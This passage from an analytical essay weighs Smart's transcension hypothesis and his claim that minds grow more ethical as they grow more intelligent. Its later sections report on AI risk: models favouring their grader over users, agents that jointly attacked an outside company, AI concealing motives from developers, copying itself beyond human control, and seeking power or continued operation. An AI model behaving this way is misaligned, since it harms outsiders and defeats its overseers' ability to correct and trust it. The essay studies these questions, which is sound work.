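times the rate of a distant clock. For a hole with Jupiter's mass, $r_g$ is about 2.8 meters. For one local year to equal a billion years outside, $r$ must exceed $r_g$ by about $3 \times 10^{-18}$ meters, a few hundred times less than the radius of a proton. Space is so stretched there that a ruler lowered to the horizon would measure this gap as about 6 nanometers, or a few dozen atoms. Anything hovering at that height would need an engine that could resist more than $10^{24}$ times Earth's gravity.

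An orbit around a black hole needs no engine but slows time much less. Pavlov (2012) reports in *On the possibility of observation of the future* that time on the closest stable orbit around a nonrotating hole slows by a factor of only 1.4. Around a hole spinning at 99.8 percent of the maximum rate, the usual limit for natural black holes, the factor is 10.8 on the closest stable orbit and 43.8 on a closer, unstable one. Pavlov's formula implies that a factor of a billion on a stable orbit would require a spin within about $3 \times 10^{-27}$ of the maximum.

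The remaining option is to fall into the black hole. In *Is it possible to see the infinite future of the Universe*, Grib and Pavlov (2009) showed that an astronaut falling into a nonrotating hole would not see the universe's whole future in a flash, though popular books often claim this and Smart's paper suggests something similar. A distant observer never sees the astronaut cross the horizon, but the crossing takes a finite time on the astronaut's own clock, and only a finite amount of light catches up. By Grib and Pavlov's formulas, someone dropped from 11 meters above the center of a Jupiter-mass hole would fall for 111 nanoseconds before crossing the horizon. In that time they would see 102 nanoseconds of events at the starting point, slightly less than if they had stayed there. Once inside, they would hit the center within 15 nanoseconds.

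Krasnikov (2008), in *Falling into the Schwarzschild black hole. Important details*, reached the same conclusion but added an exception that may help Smart's case. Rotating and charged holes have a second, inner horizon, and in the idealized equations someone crossing it sees the entire history of the outside universe. But the light arrives with unlimited energy and may destroy both the inner horizon and the traveler. Grib and Pavlov regarded the question as open. *On strategies of motion under the black hole horizon* (2019) finds that a rocket lets an astronaut see more of the future, a finite stretch with no fixed upper limit. So physics permits forward time travel near a black hole, but it would take enormous resources, and falling in isn't enough.

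### A ban on messages

If civilizations disappear into inner space within a few centuries of inventing radio, they have little time to talk to each other, because a question and its answer might take thousands of years to travel between them. They could still send one-way messages and probes, but Smart predicts that advanced civilizations will forbid both.

Smart argues that messages from advanced civilizations would reduce diversity. A young civilization that received an encyclopedia from an older one would probably copy it, then reach its own transcension with fewer ideas that were new to anyone else. If civilizations eventually merge and learn from one another, each learns less when the others are too alike. This would give advanced civilizations a motive to behave as the astronomer John Ball proposed in his 1973 zoo hypothesis, which holds that they know about us and deliberately keep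 quiet.

The argument depends on the merger and assumes that contact reduces variety overall. Contact sometimes creates variety, as when musicians adopt another country's instruments and invent a new style. Smart writes in *The transcension hypothesis* that messages "may provably reduce" diversity, but a proof would need a model of how civilizations respond to what they learn. He would also have to explain why no civilization breaks the rule. Ćirković criticizes the zoo hypothesis on this point, because it requires every civilization in the galaxy to follow the same policy. He adds that it makes no testable predictions if those civilizations are powerful enough to hide.

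### What astronomers could look for

Smart's first prediction is that each civilization's radio, television and radar leakage should reliably stop when it develops machine intelligence. He allows for brief broadcasts from young civilizations, so listening is still worthwhile. He estimates that between 20 and 20,000 civilizations in our galaxy may be detectable now, assuming 2 million to 2 billion civilizations in all, each producing signals for about 200 years.

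These numbers don't fit together unless the timing is very odd. If $N$ civilizations arise at a steady rate over a period $T$, and each is detectable for $L$ years, the number detectable at any moment is

$$\frac{N L}{T}.$$

With 2 million civilizations and 20 current signals, $T$ is 20 million years, and the upper figures give the same result. All the civilizations would have had to arise within a period less than half a percent as long as Earth's history. Given the planet ages that Ćirković reports, 5 billion years is more reasonable, which lowers the estimate to between 0.08 and 80 signals. That makes the silence easier for Smart to explain, but it also means astronomers may have no signal to monitor. Even if they did and it stopped, the civilization might have destroyed itself or switched to cables.

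Smart's second prediction is that planets with signs of life should be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy than farther out, because he expects civilizations to have arisen earliest toward the center. Astronomers can't test this until they find life elsewhere, and they would also have to rule out natural causes, such as supernovae, which are more frequent toward the center and could sterilize planets there. A more specific sign would be a planet that still tugs on its star but reflects no light and never dims the star by passing in front of it, since a planet that became a black hole would keep its mass but shrink.

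Smart's most distinctive prediction is a class of X-ray binaries, pairs in which a dense object pulls gas from a star and heats it until it emits X-rays. He expects some in which the star outweighs the dense object by about 1,000 to 1, the ratio of the Sun to Jupiter. Dying stars leave black holes far more massive than that, so a confirmed case would be remarkable. The main natural explanation would be a black hole formed in the early universe. But if such a hole took in gas as fast as it steadily could, it would double its mass roughly every 30 million years and soon be too massive to fit the predicted ratio. If it took in gas slowly enough to stay small, it would be faint and easy to miss.

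Smart's colleague Clément Vidal has proposed candidates that astronomers can already study. He suggests that some known binaries, in which a white dwarf or neutron star draws gas from its companion, are "stellivores", or civilizations that feed on stars. Ordinary physics explains the gas flows in these systems well, so evidence for his idea would have to be behavior that looks regulated and that no natural model can reproduce. Even such evidence would support only the general idea of feeding on stars, not planet-mass black holes, because white dwarfs and neutron stars have about as much mass as the Sun.

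Searches have provided stronger evidence against large-scale expansion than against Smart's hypothesis. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reviews a survey that used NASA's WISE satellite to look for galaxies whose starlight had become waste heat, as it would if a Type III civilization were using most of it. The survey found no obvious cases. Smart would expect that result, but so would anyone who thinks civilizations are extremely rare or expand without using much energy.

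### One exception is enough

Most civilizations could go inward and the galaxy would still fill up if a single one did not. The astronomer and novelist David Brin has made the point with "biker gangs", groups that refuse to follow everyone else. If each of $N$ civilizations has an independent chance $p$ of producing a lasting expansion, the chance that none does is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If there are 2 million civilizations, Smart's lower figure, $p$ must be about one in 3 million for there to be an even chance of no exceptions. If there are 2 billion, $p$ must be about one in 3 billion.

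Smart replies that civilizations don't decide independently. He compares one that stays in outer space to an embryo that fails to develop, and holds that such failures are very rare late in a life cycle. This reply is better than it may sound, because Ćirković argues that a good solution to the Fermi paradox should rely on few separate causes, and Smart's single law of development would replace millions of separate choices. Ćirković places Smart's idea among the "neocatastrophic" solutions, which involve sudden change, but says that such proposals are too vague for anyone to judge whether they resolve the paradox.

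Biology gives the reply only limited support. About 3 percent of newborns have a serious birth defect, about 100,000 times the rate of one in 3 million. The failure rate per cell is tiny, which supports Smart better. An adult has some 30 trillion cells, yet most people never get cancer, in which a cell line escapes control and spreads. But bodies keep the rate that low by repairing DNA, killing faulty cells and sending immune cells to every tissue. Smart has a related idea, developmental immunity, but civilizations thousands of light-years apart couldn't police one another quickly. A failed embryo also usually dies, whereas a civilization that fails to transcend could settle the galaxy.

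Ivliev raises a further difficulty, which is that a civilization could do both. It could put nearly all its resources into inward computing and still send a few small probes to other stars, carrying archives and genomes, in case something destroyed its home. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a solar collector one kilometer square could gather in several hours. Ivliev estimates that a single civilization could seed the stars within its reach in about 10 million years. Backups are worthwhile if

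$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is now the chance of a catastrophe at home, $V$ is the value the civilization places on its survival, and $c$ is the cost of the probes.

The inequality overstates the case for probes, because it assumes that they would certainly work and ignores the danger that they might become rivals. Smart could also reply that his ban covers probes as well as messages, but his own argument gives a civilization no reason to forbid a silent archive on an airless moon, since it wouldn't make anyone less diverse. Quiet probes would also be hard to see, so an empty-looking sky is poor evidence that everyone has moved into inner space. Ivliev's own explanation is that no civilization able to launch such probes ever arose close enough to reach us.

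## Do minds become more ethical as they become more intelligent?

Smart's explanation of the silent sky requires advanced civilizations to restrain themselves, because a single one that ignored the ban on messages and probes could end the silence. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) gives a general reason to expect this restraint, arguing that ethics and empathy grow, on average, in the leading networks as they become more complex. He also believes that postbiological life, the machine successors of living things, will be more ethical, empathic and self-restrained than biological life could ever be.

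Smart does not claim that every intelligent individual is good. In the comments beneath the essay, he distinguishes universal convergences, which all systems of a certain complexity share, from majority convergences, which only most share. He counts reciprocity and the search for mutually beneficial deals as universal among humans, but he thinks most convergences are majority ones. In his view, some people will always be sociopaths or criminals, and a well-built society can police them as long as most people share its norms.

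The argument has three main premises.

1. Cooperation can leave everyone better off, so intelligent agents look for such arrangements and enforce them.
2. Networks that regulate their own members survive longer than networks that don't.
3. In a developing system, regulation improves with time, so serious deviance becomes rarer.

The first is standard game theory. A commenter named Torque offered a mechanism for the second, which Smart liked. Technology keeps increasing a species' power to destroy, so a species that doesn't become less aggressive will eventually destroy itself. A civilization with a 0.1 percent annual risk of self-destruction has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, while one with a 0.001 percent annual risk has a 90 percent chance. Nearly all old civilizations would then be of the safer sort. But a civilization can avoid destroying itself without being kind,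 for instance by watching its citizens closely and crushing dissent. Smart considers a technologically rich, centrally controlled dystopia plausible, though not probable.

Smart acknowledges that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs." He is also cautious about acting on them. At a Royal Society conference in 2010 he met the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who had been sending radio greetings to nearby stars since 1999 because he believed that anyone able to receive them would be morally better than us. Smart hopes Zaitsev was right, but he says the most helpful position is that of David Brin, who wants an international debate before anyone transmits.

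### The decline of violence

Smart's historical evidence comes mainly from the sociologist Norbert Elias, who traced growing self-restraint in Europe from about 800 to 1900, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over human history. The evidence for a decline in murder is strong. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated in 2003 that western Europe had more than 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages, compared with about 1 in recent times.

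War is harder to judge because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars of the past 2,000 years. They modeled the chance that a war kills more than $x$ people as falling roughly like

$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ below 1 for the largest wars. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, wars that kill 100 times as many people are only 10 times rarer, so the average depends mostly on wars that may not have happened yet. A long quiet period then proves little. If wars with over 10 million deaths arrive at random about once a century, the chance of going 80 years without one is about 45 percent.

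Pinker had answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He said that he was describing a past decline, not promising that it would continue, and that his book had discussed the statistics of very large wars. Later studies of wars between states disagree. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. But in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård modeled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found a shift toward less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. The decline in murder is therefore much better established than the decline in war.

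A commenter named Alex, who wrote the most detailed criticism of Smart's essay, asked whether violence in rich countries had merely become subtler, for example as imposed inequality. Smart recommended *Humankind*, in which Rutger Bregman accepts much of Pinker's thesis but argues that people lived less violently before the age of empires than Pinker had claimed. Smart concluded that the curve has "more humps" than Pinker showed. This is a significant concession because empires were more complex than the societies before them, so if violence rose when they appeared, ethics did not grow steadily with complexity.

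Even a steady decline in violence would not show what caused it. Elias stressed the growth of states that monopolized force, and Pinker added trade, literacy and reasoning. Smart proposes a "largely hidden" network of ethics and empathy, but he offers no way to measure it separately from the good behavior it is meant to explain.

### Does growing complexity protect itself?

Developmental immunity is Smart's idea that systems, like embryos, become better protected against disruption as they grow more complex. Evo Devo Universe cites the miscarriage rate, which it puts at 40 percent in the first week of pregnancy and 0.1 percent in week 42. Smart infers that a civilization as developed as ours faces a low risk of extinction.

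Alex objected that the falling rate could be survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early and leave the healthy ones behind. Suppose half of all embryos have a defect that kills 80 percent of the remaining carriers each week, and the other half face a constant weekly risk of 0.1 percent. Losses would be 40 percent in week 1, 13 percent in week 2, 3 percent in week 3 and about 0.1 percent by week 7, even though no embryo had become sturdier. In real pregnancies, the rate probably falls both because defective embryos die early and because the survivors become sturdier. Chromosomal abnormalities account for about half of early miscarriages, but a fetus near term also has working organs that an embryo lacks.

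Smart replied that he was describing how the odds of survival change with age, which is a fact about development and not a bias in anyone's perception. That is correct, but the objection was about why the odds change. His intuition is that the maturing regulatory networks matter most. If sorting matters more, the analogy is much less comforting, because we don't know whether our civilization is one of the healthy embryos.

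Alex and Smart also disagreed about why adults behave more predictably than children. Alex attributed this to cultural norms. Smart answered that culture adds variety on top of a common plan, and that even old people with few social ties settle into routines. Alex then pointed out that the brain loses connections as it matures, so it becomes more predictable while its network becomes simpler. Smart agreed that complexity can fall with age and said he had meant regulatory stability, which rises as connections disappear. But his main claim is that ethics grows with complexity, whereas in this case regulation improves as complexity falls.

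For life as a whole, Smart's evidence is its recovery from mass extinctions. He says that most species died in these events but that very little genetic diversity was lost, especially among the genes that build bodies, and that new forms then multiplied rapidly. Evo Devo Universe suggests that catastrophes can even strengthen networks with enough redundancy and diversity, and cites Taleb's work on systems that benefit from stress.

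This evidence is about life as a whole, but people worried about extinction are usually thinking of their own species. Life survived the impact that ended the Cretaceous period, but the large dinosaurs did not. If machines became Earth's leading network, human extinction could count as a successful transition. The record is also biased, since nobody would be here to study a catastrophe that had ended all complex life. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

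Alex asked what Smart meant by a "network" and what evidence showed that a network's success matters in evolution. Smart admitted that this might be difficult to answer well today, but offered life itself as an example, since its parts constantly interact and bacteria pass genes directly to one another. When Alex raised the fall of Rome, Smart answered that the network had survived the empire's failure, because monks spread useful techniques, water mills multiplied and scientific leadership moved to the Middle East. Alex replied that travel and trade had become harder, which looked like a network breaking. He added that some networks fail when they lose a single part, as many ecosystems would without honeybees.

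The disagreement about Rome shows a weakness in the theory. If Smart can choose the leading network after a collapse, he will nearly always find one that was still progressing. To test the claim, he would have to name the network and a measure of its ethics in advance.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

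Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Smart's thesis can both be right, because Bostrom's is about which minds are possible and Smart's is about which minds become common. A six-legged mammal is physically possible, but evolution has never produced one. Still, the orthogonality thesis means Smart can't infer goodness from intelligence alone. He needs to show either that intelligent agents discover moral truths and are motivated by them, or that selection favors agents that treat others well.

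Discovery is the part of Smart's account that most resembles science. In the comments, Alex recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had expected intelligence to converge across the universe because mathematics, physics and logic are the same everywhere. Smart welcomed the idea and thinks some values converge too. Alex doubted that convergence extends to values, since people spend much of their time thinking about social matters, which physical law constrains less.

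Even if values did converge, they might not be true. Evolutionary debunking arguments question moral beliefs that we may hold only because they helped our ancestors survive. An ancestor who miscounted lions was likely to be eaten, so selection gave us reasonably accurate arithmetic. But selection could have favored a belief in repaying favors whether or not any moral fact made it true. If every civilization valued reciprocity, we would know that reciprocity is useful, but not that they had all discovered the same moral truth. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments make it difficult even to state the problem of giving AI the right values. Someone who thinks morality is just a set of rules for living together will worry less about this, but would still have to say who is included.

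An agent might also know the moral truth and not care about it. A con artist, for example, can understand why a victim will feel betrayed. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) observes that two equally intelligent beings can have completely different aims, or none. One of Smart's commenters suggested that most bad acts come from impulse and poor information, which greater intelligence would correct. That is plausible for people who already mean well, but better information would make the con artist more effective.

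Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would be motivated to act on it. Bostrom replied that his thesis could hold even if this is true, since a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability such understanding requires. Smart, by contrast, writes that evolution encoded our basic ethical and empathic responses as instincts. If so, people care about one another because of how their ancestors lived, and a mind with a different history could be just as intelligent without caring. Smart's case that minds become more ethical as they become more intelligent then depends on selection.

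### Would the strong cooperate with the weak?

Selection can favor cooperation between relatives and between partners who expect to meet again. This is not enough to support Smart's optimism about machines, which requires them to treat people well after people have become much weaker than the machines.

Suppose trade with a weaker group is worth $b$ a year to a stronger one, and taking everything the weaker group has is worth $g$, once. If the stronger group values each year's gains at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's, trade is worth more when

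$$\frac{b}{1-\delta} > g.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, trade is better unless seizure is worth more than 20 years of trade. With $\delta = 0.99$, the limit rises to 100 years. This supports Smart to some extent, since a more intelligent and longer-lived agent may care more about the distant future. But as the gap in ability widens, the weaker group has less to offer, which lowers $b$, and is less able to resist, which raises $g$. The number of horses and mules in the United States, for example, fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, after engines took over most of their work.

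One answer is Smart's idea that advanced civilizations leave younger ones alone to preserve their diversity, which would give the weak something to offer. This answer depends on his unproven claim that civilizations eventually merge. It also gives machines more reason to protect distant civilizations than the one that built them, because they would already have their builders' ideas.

Humans are the only species we know of with such an advantage, and our record is mixed. One commenter pointed to factory-farmed pigs as evidence that a species can be moral toward its own members and dreadful to other species. Alex replied that legal protection for animals has grown, which is evidence for Smart's view because animals can't bargain or retaliate. But people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, a scale that industrial technology made possible.

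*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* includes the argument that human moral instincts are suited to dealing with beings that evolved alongside us, which AI did not. Machines without that shared history would be even less likely to have instincts suited to us, unless people built them in.

### Wild or domesticated AI

Whether selection will make AI kinder depends on who does the selecting. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armies amounts to natural selection on AI and will favor selfish, deceptive and power-seeking systems. Smart also reasons from evolution but reaches the opposite conclusion.

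Boudry and Friederich, in the philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, question the comparison. They grant that AI development meets the three minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, they pass traits to their successors, and some do better than others. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have produced many gentle dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They think AI is closer to dogs than to wolves, because people still decide which systems to build, copy and release. AI development also involves large planned changes and borrowing between rival designs, unlike the small inherited changes typical of evolution in the wild.

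Boudry and Friederich don't assume that a domesticated AI would be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry argues that customers generally reward safety, as they have in aviation, and that even hostile governments would not want weapons that turned on their makers. An AI that understood the selection process might hide bad motives from its developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness first arose. They don't address a separate worry, that an AI with almost any goal might seek power and try to stay running because both would help it reach that goal.

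If Boudry and Friederich are right, the character of AI will depend on what its developers reward and how accurately they can tell good conduct from its imitation. Intelligence would not produce kindness by itself. They see the danger in AI going feral, meaning that systems copy themselves and compete without human control. Smart expects machines to eventually direct their own development, with ethical results. Boudry and Friederich agree that advanced AI might plan its own development, but they think blind competition between such systems could be gravely dangerous.

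Smart's favorite example of moral progress is human self-domestication. He cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's hypothesis that early humans tamed themselves by killing or driving out their most violent members. Smart first dated the process to the past 15,000 years and linked it to a 10 percent reduction in brain size. Another commenter, Mike, objected that so recent a change should have left genetic differences in behavior between populations, which researchers have not found. Smart conceded that he had been too specific and suggested a much longer period. Mike also doubted that early societies mainly removed villains, since powerful people often kill reformers and dissidents. Smart adds that domesticated animals have brains 20 to 30 percent smaller than their wild relatives. If he is right, humans became gentler while their individual brains shrank. This is compatible with his claim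 about networks, but it gives little support to the idea that smarter individuals are kinder.

### Evidence from AI systems

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often, as one would expect if a model's character depends on what developers reward. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many AI agents had cooperated in an attack on an outside company, so cooperation within a group evidently doesn't guarantee decent treatment of outsiders.

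Smart's claim is about averages across whole networks over long periods, so neither finding refutes it. One training run without safety measures and one attack can't establish such an average, and he expects some members of any network to behave badly. He could also count the people who investigate these failures as part of a network that is learning to regulate itself.

But for the same reason, his claim offers little assurance about any particular system. It includes no rate of improvement and no limit on how far one system can depart from the average. A better average also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If a share $p$ of systems is dangerous and each does damage $h$, the expected damage per system is $p \times h$. If $p$ fell by half while $h$ rose tenfold, the expected damage would be five times as great. Smart acknowledges that technology lets people do evil on an ever larger scale,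 and he relies on the majority to restrain those who try. That works reasonably well among humans partly because no criminal is much stronger than everyone else combined, but a highly capable AI that could copy itself might be.
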